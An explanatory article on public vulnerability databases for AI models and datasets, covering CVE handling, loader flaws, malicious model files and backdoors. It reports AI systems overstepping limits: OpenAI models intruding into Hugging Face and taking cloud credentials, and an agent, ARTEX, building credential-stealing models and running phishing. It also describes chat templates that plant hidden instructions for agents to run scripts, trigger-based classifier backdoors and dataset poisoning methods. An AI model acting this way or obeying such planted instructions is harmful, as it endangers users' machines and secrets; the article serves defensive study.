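# Public vulnerability databases for open-source AI models and datasets

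## Models as software components, and how software flaws are catalogued

Public vulnerability databases for AI models and datasets list known problems in the models and data that developers download and build into their products. The idea comes from ordinary software, which has had a shared catalogue of flaws since 1999. Since 2022, several groups have tried to build one for AI.

A pretrained model is one that somebody has already trained and that others download to use or adapt. Training produces the model's weights, which are learned numbers, and a model can have from a few million to hundreds of billions of them. Few developers can afford to train their own model, so most start from a model hub, a public site from which anyone can download models and datasets. Hugging Face is the largest. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned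 every public model there on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389. Hugging Face's *Models* page had shown 3,192,960 about a month earlier. If the two counts measure the same thing, the hub is gaining nearly 2,800 models a day.

Each model sits in a repository, the page and files on the hub that its owner can change at any time. Hugging Face builds its repositories on Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code. Each repository keeps a history of commits, which are saved sets of changes. The weights fill one or more files, often very large ones. A configuration file gives the model's design, such as how many layers it has. A tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces the model processes, and a model card describes the model for human readers. Some repositories also hold Python code, usually because the design is too new or unusual for the standard libraries. To run the model,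 a developer uses a loader, a software library that reads these files and prepares the model for use. Models, datasets and the code that loads and runs them become AI components once somebody builds them into another product.

### From one model to many

People soon adapt and copy a popular model. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, so that a general model becomes good at a specific task, such as sorting customer complaints. Merging combines models without any training, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights of two models of the same design. Compression stores each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, cuts the file to about a quarter of its size and lets the model run on a personal computer. Some people simply copy the files to a new repository or to another hub, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

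A model derived from another can easily be downloaded more often than the original. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's list of trending models showed about 14,000 downloads for flint, a language model from RecursiveSI, and 178,000 for a version that another account, Unsloth, had converted to GGUF, a single-file format for personal computers. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 117,000 downloads, and one GGUF version had 1.38 million. A warning attached only to the original names would have missed most of the people downloading these models.

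Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced the reuse of one small sentiment-classification model with more than 655,000 downloads. A scanner had flagged the model as unsafe or suspicious because its file format, pickle, can carry instructions that the loader executes. Such a flag does not prove that anyone put hostile code in the file. They found 24 models fine-tuned from it, some still in pickle format; 82 public apps on Hugging Face that used it; and 594 references to it in 449 code repositories, five of which shipped it inside production software images. The figure of 24 is probably too low, because they traced parentage through a tag in each model's description, which uploaders can leave blank.

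### The life of an ordinary CVE

In 1999 every security vendor had its own names for flaws, and comparing the output of two tools took a lot of manual work, according to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024). MITRE, an American non-profit, started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme to give each publicly disclosed flaw one shared number. The first year produced 321 records, each with an identifier, a short description and a reference. MITRE assigned almost all the numbers itself until 2016, when the programme began spreading the work among CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign CVE identifiers within an agreed scope, often their own products. By September 2024 there were 408 CNAs in 40 countries.

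The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker could use such a weakness to read secret data, make unauthorized changes or stop the product from working.

A late 2025 flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages, shows the whole process. React's Server Components feature lets part of a page's code run on the website's server. The visitor's browser sends a request, which React decodes into a function call. Because the decoding was unsafe, anyone on the internet could send a specially built request, without logging in, and make the server run code of their choosing.

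Lachlan Davidson reported the React flaw on 29 November through Meta's bug bounty, which rewards people who report flaws. Meta's security researchers confirmed it the next day. A fix was ready by 1 December, and the team began working with hosting companies and affected projects before the flaw was made public. On 3 December React (2025) released repaired versions and disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-55182. Meta is a CNA, so it could issue the number as well as receive the report.

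Meta's record, reproduced on CIRCL's *CVE-2025-55182 (GCVE-0-2025-55182)* page, lists three affected packages, a range of versions and a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of programming mistake. The type is CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, which means that a program rebuilds an object from an outsider's data without making sure the data is harmless. Loading a stranger's pickle file is the same kind of mistake.

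The record then went to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST runs. The NVD republishes CVE records and adds detail to some of them, which NIST calls enrichment. Since April 2026 NIST has enriched only records that meet set criteria, Computer Weekly reported. NVD's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) entry shows NIST's analysis on 5 December, which lists affected products in a standard naming scheme and includes Next.js, a web framework that contains the React code. The same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws already under attack. CISA first set a deadline of 26 December for action, then brought it forward to 12 December.

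The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. An attacker can exploit it over the network without special conditions, an account or any action by a user. The damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high for all three. Version 3.1 of the system gives the flaw 3.9 for ease of attack and 6.0 for impact. Because the damage can spread, the formula multiplies their sum by 1.08, which gives about 10.7, and caps the result at 10.

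Most developers never read these records and instead learn about flaws from a scanner. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, published its own advisory about three hours after the NVD entry appeared. Its Dependabot service compares such advisories with the list of packages each project depends on. According to GitHub's *About Dependabot alerts*, the developer gets a link to the affected file, the severity, and the fixed version if one exists. For a site built on Next.js 15.0, the fix was a one-line command that installs version 15.0.5.

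All this needs a named product, a known range of affected versions, somebody responsible for the product, and a fix. Under the CVE rules, a record must identify at least one affected product and, with a narrow exception, the type or cause of the flaw. It *should* also give the fixed versions. A CNA should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, although without one, a developer who receives an alert can do little except stop using the product.

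Even React's vulnerability records had inconsistent names and versions. Meta's record gives one affected range, from 19.0.0 up to 19.2.0, which includes the repaired versions 19.0.1 and 19.1.2. A tool that took this range literally would flag software that users had already patched. OSV's *React Server Components are Vulnerable to RCE* (2025) republishes GitHub's advisory, which avoids the problem by splitting the range into three, each with its own fixed version. NIST listed the product as "react", while GitHub listed the three helper packages that contain the vulnerable code. Many sites use React without a server component, and the React team told their owners that the flaw did not affect them. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* notes that a second identifier, CVE-2025-66478, was merged into the first. People resolved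 these discrepancies quickly because everyone involved knew what React was and who maintained it.

### The same steps for a downloaded model

Davidson had a bug bounty to write to. When someone finds a problem in a model from a hub, the model's publisher may be identified only by a username with no contact details, or may have lost interest a year ago.

A model's uploader may also be the attacker, in which case there is no point in reporting the problem to them. Düzgün describes an account called Mir2k that published two models with a Windows remote-access program hidden in their files. On 26 November 2026 the account rewrote each model's chat template, the text pattern that software wraps around every prompt, so that the model would generate a request for its user to run the command that unpacks the program.

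Under the CVE rules, a flaw can get a record even if the supplier is missing or does not respond. Once a flaw is public, the CNA with the most suitable scope has 72 hours to respond. After that, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and can direct another CNA to assign the number. However, people still dispute whether a bad model can count as a vulnerability.

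Identifying the affected product by name is also difficult. A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a title, and a copy gets a new account name by default. Hugging Face's *Next Steps* guide describes a "Duplicate this model" button that makes such a copy almost instantly, unless the owner has disabled copying or restricted access. The CVE rules require a single identifier where several products share the same vulnerable code. If a CNA applied that rule to models, one record might have to cover a parent model and dozens of renamed copies, which someone would first have to find.

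Versions are harder still, because a model's versions aren't numbered in order. React's are, so software can check whether a version falls in the range "19.2.0 up to but not including 19.2.1". A model's versions are commits, which Git identifies by long strings of letters and digits that don't show which came first. The order is recorded in the repository's history, but the duplicate button squashes that history into a single commit, so the identifier of the bad version in the original does not exist in the copy. Owners can attach readable tags to their commits, but they don't have to. Many developers don't choose a version and download whatever the repository holds that day, so they can get a malicious model under the same name as one that passed inspection a few days earlier.

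In ordinary software, whether a vulnerability alert covers a component can depend on how a project refers to it. For example, GitHub's alerts cover reusable automation scripts when a project refers to them by version number, but not by commit.

The scanner has little to match without a name and a version. Dependabot reads the files in which a project declares its packages, and the package systems that GitHub lists for it, such as npm for JavaScript and Cargo for Rust, distribute code. A model usually appears in a project as a string in the program's code, passed to a loader. To find out who was using flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues had to search GitHub for the exact names. They found 3,757 of the 16,977 flagged models on their list, in more than 5,000 code repositories. The search would have missed renamed models and those whose names a program assembles as it runs. Dependabot would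 miss a model like Mir2k's both because the model is not a declared package and because Dependabot does not issue alerts for malware.

CVSS severity scores work for some flaws in AI models, such as a model file that runs an attacker's code. They fit badly when a model gives subtly wrong medical advice, because nobody has broken into a system and the harm depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer.

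Flaws in a model's weights are harder to fix than flaws in code. React's developers changed some code, but a model's behaviour comes from a great many numbers acting together, so there is no bad line to delete. The owner may have to retrain the model or withdraw it, and retraining does not always remove the problem. Repair is easier when the problem lies outside the weights. An owner can move the same numbers from pickle to Safetensors, a format with no executable instructions, and Düzgün offers a tool that rebuilds a GGUF file without the hidden parts and leaves the weights unchanged.

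But repairing a parent model does not repair the models derived from it. Each of the 24 models fine-tuned from the sentiment classifier stays unchanged until its owner acts. Software built on React also needed separate fixes, including seven patched releases for Next.js alone. The React team could identify the frameworks that contained its code and work with affected projects before the flaw became public, but the owner of a popular model often does not know who has copied it.

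### Four different problems

People use "vulnerability" for several things that can go wrong with an AI component, and the databases differ considerably in which ones they record.

A flaw in a loader is a mistake in the software that reads a model's files, so the model's author may have done nothing wrong. The loader has a name, numbered versions and maintainers who can issue a fix, so the process that worked for React works here unchanged.

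A malicious file is built to do harm when someone loads or uses it, by running code or by carrying a hidden program, as Mir2k's did. It might not exploit a mistake in the loader, since a loader that executes the instructions in a pickle file is working as designed. The usual remedy is to take the file down and warn the people who have it.

A model's answers can be harmful even when its files are clean. Someone who backdoors a model trains it to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. Other models behave badly without anyone intending it, for instance by producing insecure code. Checking the file format won't reveal either problem, so somebody has to test what the model does.

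Flaws can also enter a step earlier, through the training dataset. A dataset may contain examples that an attacker planted, which is called data poisoning, or material that should never have been included. Anyone who trains on it can pass the problem to a new model with a different name and different files. Deleting the dataset does not change models already trained on it.

One incident can fall into more than one of these categories. A hostile file may exploit a flaw in a loader, and poisoned data is a common way to create a backdoor. Mir2k's altered template made a model behave strangely, which is what victims would have seen, but it belongs with the malicious files because the model's weights were harmless.

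## How a downloaded model can run an attacker's code

Mir2k's models harmed a computer only if the user copied a command from the model's answer and ran it. Other attacks require much less of the victim. In the oldest kind, the attacker's code runs while the model is loading, before anyone types a prompt. That code normally has the same permissions as the user who loaded the model. On a laptop it can usually access saved passwords and private files, and on a company server it may access the keys to databases and cloud accounts.

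### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to disk, and PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building neural networks, has long used it to save model weights. A pickle file is a small program, and loading the file means running it. Python works through the instructions: store this number, gather these items into a list, look up the function with this name, call it with these values. The last two instructions exist because programmers can define new types of object, and Python may have to call a type's own code to rebuild one.

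By default, the file can name any function for the loader to call, including standard Python functions that run operating-system commands. When the user loads the model with one ordinary line of code, the loader makes those calls, and any commands the attacker included run on the user's machine. The same file can also contain working weights, so the model may work normally afterwards.

PyTorch's main defence is a setting called `weights_only`, which has been on by default since version 2.6. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) explains that the setting restricts the loader to simple values and tensors, the grids of numbers that hold the weights, and stops the file from importing anything else. But the user then has to get the code for the model's design separately, and if that code comes from a stranger, running it carries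 the same risk.

### Python code in the repository

Most people load models from Hugging Face through one of the company's libraries, such as transformers (mainly for text) or diffusers (for images, video and audio). If the library lacks the code for a model's design, the model's repository can supply it, and the configuration file names the Python file to run.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes what happens next in diffusers. The user calls the standard loading function with a repository name. The library reads the configuration, finds that the model needs custom code, and stops with an error message. The message links to the code and includes the setting that allows it to run, `trust_remote_code=True`. If the user sets this, the library downloads the Python file and imports it, which runs the code.

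This safeguard only works if somebody reads the code, and a hurried user can add the setting without doing so. Even if the user does read the code, their approval also applies to any changes the owner makes before the next download.

PyTorch Hub, which loads models directly from GitHub, has even weaker safeguards. Its loading function downloads a repository and runs the model-loading code in it, and Digregorio and colleagues found no automatic scanning or integrity checks by the hub.

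Processing a dataset can also run an attacker's code. In July 2026, a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software Hugging Face uses to process uploaded data and ran code on one of the company's machines. From there, the intruder collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later said that the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI had weakened their safeguards for a test. According to Zaban and Shani, Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public models or datasets.

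### Loader flaws that defeat the safeguards

Both of these safeguards have failed because of mistakes in the loaders. The PyTorch case, CVE-2025-32434, became public in April 2025. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a specially built file could run code even when the user had followed the standard advice and turned on `weights_only`. Version 2.6 contains the fix.

The flaw in transformers, CVE-2026-4372, was in how the library handled a model's configuration file. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that an attacker could set a field meant for the library's internal use to the name of another repository. The library would then download and run Python code from that repository, even with `trust_remote_code` set to False. The user saw no warning and didn't have to do anything unusual. The model's own repository didn't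 need to contain any code, so a user who checked it for malicious Python files would have found none.

Pluto Security found that the flaw affects only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional kernels package installed. Those users were exposed for about six months, from 29 August 2025 until Hugging Face released version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026. The CVE description, which Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, republishes in *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), instead lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. If Pluto Security is right, a scanner that relies on that description will wrongly flag years of older releases.

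Several flaws in Diffusers had the same cause. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in a later one, so an attacker only had to make the later step find code that the check had missed. Zaban and Shani found two ways to do this.

The first, CVE-2026-44827, came from a mistake in how the library built a filename. If the user hadn't asked for custom code, Python stored the special value None. The checking step handled this correctly, but the loading step turned None into text, added ".py", and looked for a file called None.py. If the repository contained one, the library ran it. The file could also return a working image generator, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

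The second, CVE-2026-45804, depended on timing. The library fetched the configuration file, checked it, and then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could get unchecked code onto the user's machine. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds, and the attack failed if the user already had the files from an earlier download.

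An attacker would be very unlikely to hit such a short gap for a chosen victim, but could try repeatedly on a popular model. If a repository gets 100,000 first-time downloads a day, a little over one a second, well-timed changes would catch about one victim for every three attempts on average. The attacker would need control of a popular repository, though, which is much harder to get than a new account.

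The GitHub user Vancir reported three more variants, which share the identifier CVE-2026-44513. In one, the user loads a model from one repository and custom code from another, and the library looks for the code in the wrong repository. In another, the model is already on the user's disk, so the library skips the download step, which includes the check.

Diffusers has roughly seven million downloads a month. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the fix as moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani also reported a similar timing problem in transformers. After a user approves a repository's code, the library sometimes fetches a newer version than the one it had just looked up. It prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Choosing a fixed commit avoids this.

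All three libraries released their fixes before the CVE records were published, about two weeks before for the None.py flaw and roughly eleven weeks before for the flaws in PyTorch and transformers. Developers who routinely install new releases were therefore protected weeks earlier than those who wait for a security alert.

### How well "safe" loading holds up

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano examined whether promises of safe loading were true. They read the official documentation of five widely used frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs, then selected the products that promised security and let people share a complete model rather than only its weights. On the framework side, this left Keras, which has a setting called safe mode, and Skops, a format for scikit-learn models that Hugging Face introduced in 2022. Of the five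 hubs, only Hugging Face documented any scanning.

Reading the source code of Keras and Skops revealed six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code. Until then, no flaw in Keras's safe mode had a CVE identifier, and only one flaw in Skops did.

| Software | Why the safeguard failed | CVE identifier | Severity (CVSS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | The loader accepted almost any Python function as a layer of the model | CVE-2025-1550 | 7.3 |
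| Keras | A file could use Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off during loading | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 | 8.6 for both |
| Keras | The loader ignored the safe-mode setting for files in an older format | CVE-2025-9905 | 7.3 |
| Skops | The loader checked an object's type but not which of its attributes the file used | CVE-2025-54413 | 8.7 |
| Skops | The loader checked a function's full name, then used only part of it | CVE-2025-54412 | 8.7 |
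| Skops | A tool for writing model cards loaded pickle files without warning | CVE-2025-54886 | 8.4 |

Keras and Skops both describe a model in JSON, a plain text format for data. The JSON contains the names of Python functions and classes, which the loader turns back into working code, so loading the file can run code even though people tend to assume that data can't. Safety depends on how well the loader checks the names. Keras fixed the first flaw by accepting names only from a short list of trusted modules, mostly its own. The second flaw let attackers get around that fix by using functions inside Keras.

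When the researchers reported the third Keras flaw, Google's security team declined to fix it and said that it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. It added, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3.

The researchers also uploaded their six test files to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. The hub marked two of the Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners could read the format, which Hugging Face itself promotes as secure. It also marked some harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

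The wording of these settings affects how people judge the risk. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the study was about security. When shown a line of code that loaded a Keras model with safe mode off, 44 worried that it might run hostile code. Only eight worried with safe mode on, although safe mode had flaws that could have let such code run. Average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. For PyTorch's `weights_only`, whose name doesn't mention safety, it rose from 5.9 to 7.0. Thirty-nine said they would feel more comfortable with a model from a hub that scans its files. The sample is small, and the researchers found participants through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures don't mean much, but a drop from 44 to eight is unlikely to be due to chance.

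Fixes also reach users slowly. After Keras 3.9.0 came out with security fixes, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer releases.

### Chat templates and unused space in GGUF files

GGUF files contain no Python, and the programs that run them, such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, don't execute anything stored in the weights. Attackers have used two other parts of the file.

The first is the chat template, a short program in a language called Jinja. Before each reply, the software uses the template to turn the conversation into the exact text the model receives. A template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Düzgün notes that llama.cpp and similar programs run the template in a restricted environment where it can't reach the operating system. The harm therefore comes later, when a person runs a command from the model's answer, or when an AI agent (a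 model with tools for acting on a computer) runs it without asking.

Researchers knew about this attack before anyone had seen attackers use it. Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. Fogel and colleagues (2026), whose work Düzgün cites, then tested the attack on 18 models and four programs that run them. They included templates that stay inactive until a certain phrase appears and others that take over an agent's use of its tools.

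The second part is the space after the weights. A table near the start of a GGUF file gives the position and size of each tensor, and the software reads only the data at those positions. Someone can append a program to the end of the file, and the model will load and run as before.

#### Mir2k

The Mir2k account combined the two. On 22 November 2026, when it was new, it created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two held "uncensored" versions of language models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reconstructs the dates of these uploads as 22 and 24 November. Both files already had a Windows program attached to the end, but their templates were clean, and anyone who tried the models in those first days would have found that they worked.

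In one file, the account added about half a megabyte of filler after the program so that a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, it compressed the program to remove the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

On 26 November the account replaced both templates. The new ones told the model, in French, to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool. If the user ran the command, it copied the hidden program out of the model file and started it. This version looked for the model only in the Downloads folder. Later that day the account replaced the templates again with a version that searched the user's whole profile.

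The program, called ollie, steals passwords from the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers and targets two cryptocurrency wallets. It can record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and it mines the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer is idle, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). A scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes. It also marks itself as a critical Windows process, so ending it crashes the computer.

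#### timdedid

An account called timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen model that used a different trick, aimed at people who use AI agents. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Most chatbot users would soon type that phrase. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

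#### How many people were affected

By 27 November the five repositories had 2,428 downloads between them: 1,946 for Mir2k's two models and 482 for timdedid's three. Düzgün's headline calls these "2400+ Victims", which is too strong, because one person can download a model several times and nobody knows how many people ran the PowerShell line or let an agent run the script. Mir2k's altered templates had also been online for only a day or two when Düzgün counted. Copies of Mir2k's models downloaded before that contain the hidden program but nothing that would start it.

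Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. A copy of timdedid's model was still available that day on Ollama's own hub, where it had been downloaded 173 times. KIberblick confirmed it was the same file by comparing its SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the one Düzgün had published.

### Familiar names

An attacker also has to get people to choose the malicious repository, and the easiest way is to use a name they already trust. The user searches for a well-known model, picks a convincing result and follows its instructions. The attack may then use any of the routes above, or an ordinary program that the page recommends running.

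In May 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer investigated a repository that posed as OpenAI's and distributed information-stealing software. It had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. Claw Times reports that most of the likes appeared to come from automatically created accounts, and that someone may have inflated the download count too. HiddenLayer also found the repository's malicious loader in other repositories.

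High numbers like these make a repository look safe, but they are easy to fake. KIberblick suggests starting from the website of the company that made the model and following its link to the hub. This works for official releases but helps less with the compressed and "uncensored" versions many people want, since these often come from someone else.

### What Safetensors does and doesn't fix

A Safetensors file begins with a list of each tensor's name, shape, number type and position, and the rest is numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to name or call a function, so loading the weights doesn't run a program, whereas loading a pickle file does.

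The format also prevents Mir2k's method of hiding a program. Düzgün points out that the Safetensors loader refuses any file that the listed tensors don't fill exactly, so there is no spare room at the end. An attacker could still hide data in the weights themselves. A 2021 technique called EvilModel stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where it made little difference to the results. Such data does nothing until another program extracts and runs it.

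Safetensors protects only the weights file, and a repository has several others. The chat template is usually in a separate text file, where an attacker can change it just as easily as in GGUF. The repository can also include custom Python code, which runs if the user allows it. To exploit the 2026 transformers flaw, an attacker only had to change a configuration file. A fake repository can also use Safetensors, which may make it look more trustworthy.

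Digregorio and colleagues limited their study to formats that the frameworks' own documentation recommends, so they did not test Safetensors, and the six flaws they found are not evidence against it. Safetensors is also much simpler than the formats they broke. It doesn't store a whole model, so its loader doesn't have to turn names back into code.

### A campaign by an AI agent

An attack in November 2026 used three of these routes in a single model. JFrog, a software security company, traced it to ARTEX, an AI agent that is designed to attack computer systems and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings.

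On 24 November a new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, after Meta's Llama family. The configuration file pointed to custom Python code that would run if the user set `trust_remote_code`. Two pickle files contained the same attack, in case the user loaded those instead. Unlike Mir2k's templates, the chat template was written to break out of its restricted environment and run code directly.

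An up-to-date system would have stopped two of the three routes. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files by default, and transformers runs chat templates in a restricted environment. Some servers that run models for other programs don't restrict templates, so the malicious template could have worked there. The custom Python code didn't rely on a software flaw and needed only a user willing to trust it.

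Once running, the code collected environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts and often include passwords and access keys. It also looked for the token that a program uses to identify itself to Kubernetes, a system for managing large groups of servers. It then uploaded everything to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that monitors its network for unusual destinations might not notice the upload, because its servers regularly contact Hugging Face.

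The code first ran on the machine where the agent had built it, fourteen seconds after the upload and apparently as a test. It published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and the agent's task list, which showed that the agent was also running a phishing server. The leak allowed JFrog to identify ARTEX but not the person directing it.

The agent then created nine malformed repositories to test how a loader handled tokenizers. About five hours after the first model, the same account, by then renamed, published mistral-7b-utterance. This model still contained the Python code but had no weights, so there was no pickle file for a scanner to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The code searched for folders and database settings that suggest the target was one particular model-serving platform.

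Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had sent back data from a real victim. ThreatRoundup lists no CVE identifier for the campaign.

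## Backdoored weights and poisoned datasets

The attacks by ARTEX, Mir2k and timdedid all left something in a file that an inspector could find, such as Python code or a rewritten template, but a backdoor in the weights leaves no such evidence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners as the first defence against tampered code. A scanner has nothing to match in the weights, however, because the hidden rule is spread through the same numbers the model uses for its ordinary work.

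### How training creates a backdoor

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models, some of them safety classifiers that label a message "safe" or "unsafe". Their training data for a classifier had three parts:

- harmful messages labelled "unsafe", which teach the model its job;
- harmful messages with a trigger added, such as the word "pls", labelled "safe";
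- harmless messages labelled "safe".

Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the given labels more likely. The two sets of harmful messages differ only in whether they contain the trigger, so the model's answer comes to depend on it. The attacker doesn't have to choose which weights change. In most of these models, poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data, and the attacker's pool held fewer than a thousand of them.

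Suppose a company tests a clean classifier and a backdoored one on 1,000 messages, none of which contains the trigger:

| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 harmless messages | 480 correct | 480 correct |
| 500 harmful messages | 480 correct | 480 correct |
| **Score on the ordinary test** | **96%** | **96%** |
| The same 500 harmful messages with the trigger added | 480 correct | 25 correct |

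The company doesn't know the trigger, so it never runs the last test. Even if two of the harmful messages happened to contain the trigger, the backdoored model's score would fall only to 95.8%. Chance alone moves a score of 96% on 1,000 messages by about 0.6 points in either direction, so nobody would notice the drop.

The real models behaved similarly. In the strongest case for a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, the classifier labeled none of the harmful messages as safe without the trigger and 70% with it. Average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of a clean model's. Scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10 points for some attacks, but detecting the shift requires a clean model with otherwise identical training, which someone downloading from a hub rarely has.

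The same attack succeeded only 15% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama classifier, and Hughes and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size.

The trigger can also be a topic instead of a phrase. Some of the models wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up but otherwise behaved normally. Another learned to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, but also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time. A search for odd strings would miss triggers like these.

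An attacker who has a model's weights can add a backdoor without poisoned data. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) studies backdoors created by directly editing a small number of weights after training.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Discarding a model's weights and retraining it on clean data removes a backdoor in the weights, but not an architectural backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced this attack, which puts the hidden rule in the model's computation graph, the sequence of operations that turns an input into an answer.

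An attacker can backdoor an image classifier by adding a branch that checks a corner of the picture for a certain pattern and, if the pattern is there, adds a large number to the score for "cat". The branch uses only ordinary arithmetic, with no system commands or network connections. Retraining changes the model's weights but does not remove the branch.

An attacker can spread the backdoor by publishing code for a new model design that other people reuse, or by sharing a model in a file format that stores the whole graph. A Safetensors file alone can't contain the backdoor, so a user who loads the weights into a trusted library's own code for that design avoids it.

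Someone who reads the graph could find the branch, but people often miss it. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a test by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added section. Some designs are even harder to spot because the hidden path repeatedly leaves and rejoins the main one.

### Poisoning the web pages a dataset points to

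Someone other than a model's publisher can backdoor the model by planting examples in the data it is trained on.

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for instance, contains five billion addresses with captions but leaves out the images, which would take up several hundred terabytes and raise copyright problems. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the maintainers made the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures from the same addresses.

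In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that $60 a year, at 2023 prices, would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, they bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

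They didn't poison any of them, and their servers returned an error. To estimate the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label they wanted. They got a safety filter to flag a harmless image as pornographic in more than 90% of attempts.

Carlini and colleagues showed that the attack was cheap and that people were still downloading the data. They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none, though in one dataset a reseller had bought a domain and was serving advertisements in place of the pictures.

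A dataset's maintainers can prevent the swap by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, so that the downloader can discard any image that doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted hashes after the researchers contacted them.

The protection discards a lot of data, though. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a site resizing its pictures.

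### Poisoning the dataset file

Other datasets contain the data itself, so buying a domain later has no effect. The attacker has to get the bad examples in before the maintainers save the file.

Wikipedia, a common source of training text, publishes full copies of its English edition twice a month. The copying process goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but an attacker could make an edit just before the article is copied, and the saved copy would keep it permanently.

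"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in the snapshots used for training. The researchers based this on past editing records and made no edits themselves. The figure does not account for rate limits and account bans, which would prevent editing on that scale. Smaller editions were often more exposed, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages examined.

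An attacker can also write a dataset from scratch and upload it to a hub, or get a job with a contractor that produces fine-tuning examples. These attacks don't depend on when someone saves the file, but they do require someone to choose that dataset.

### The 250-document study

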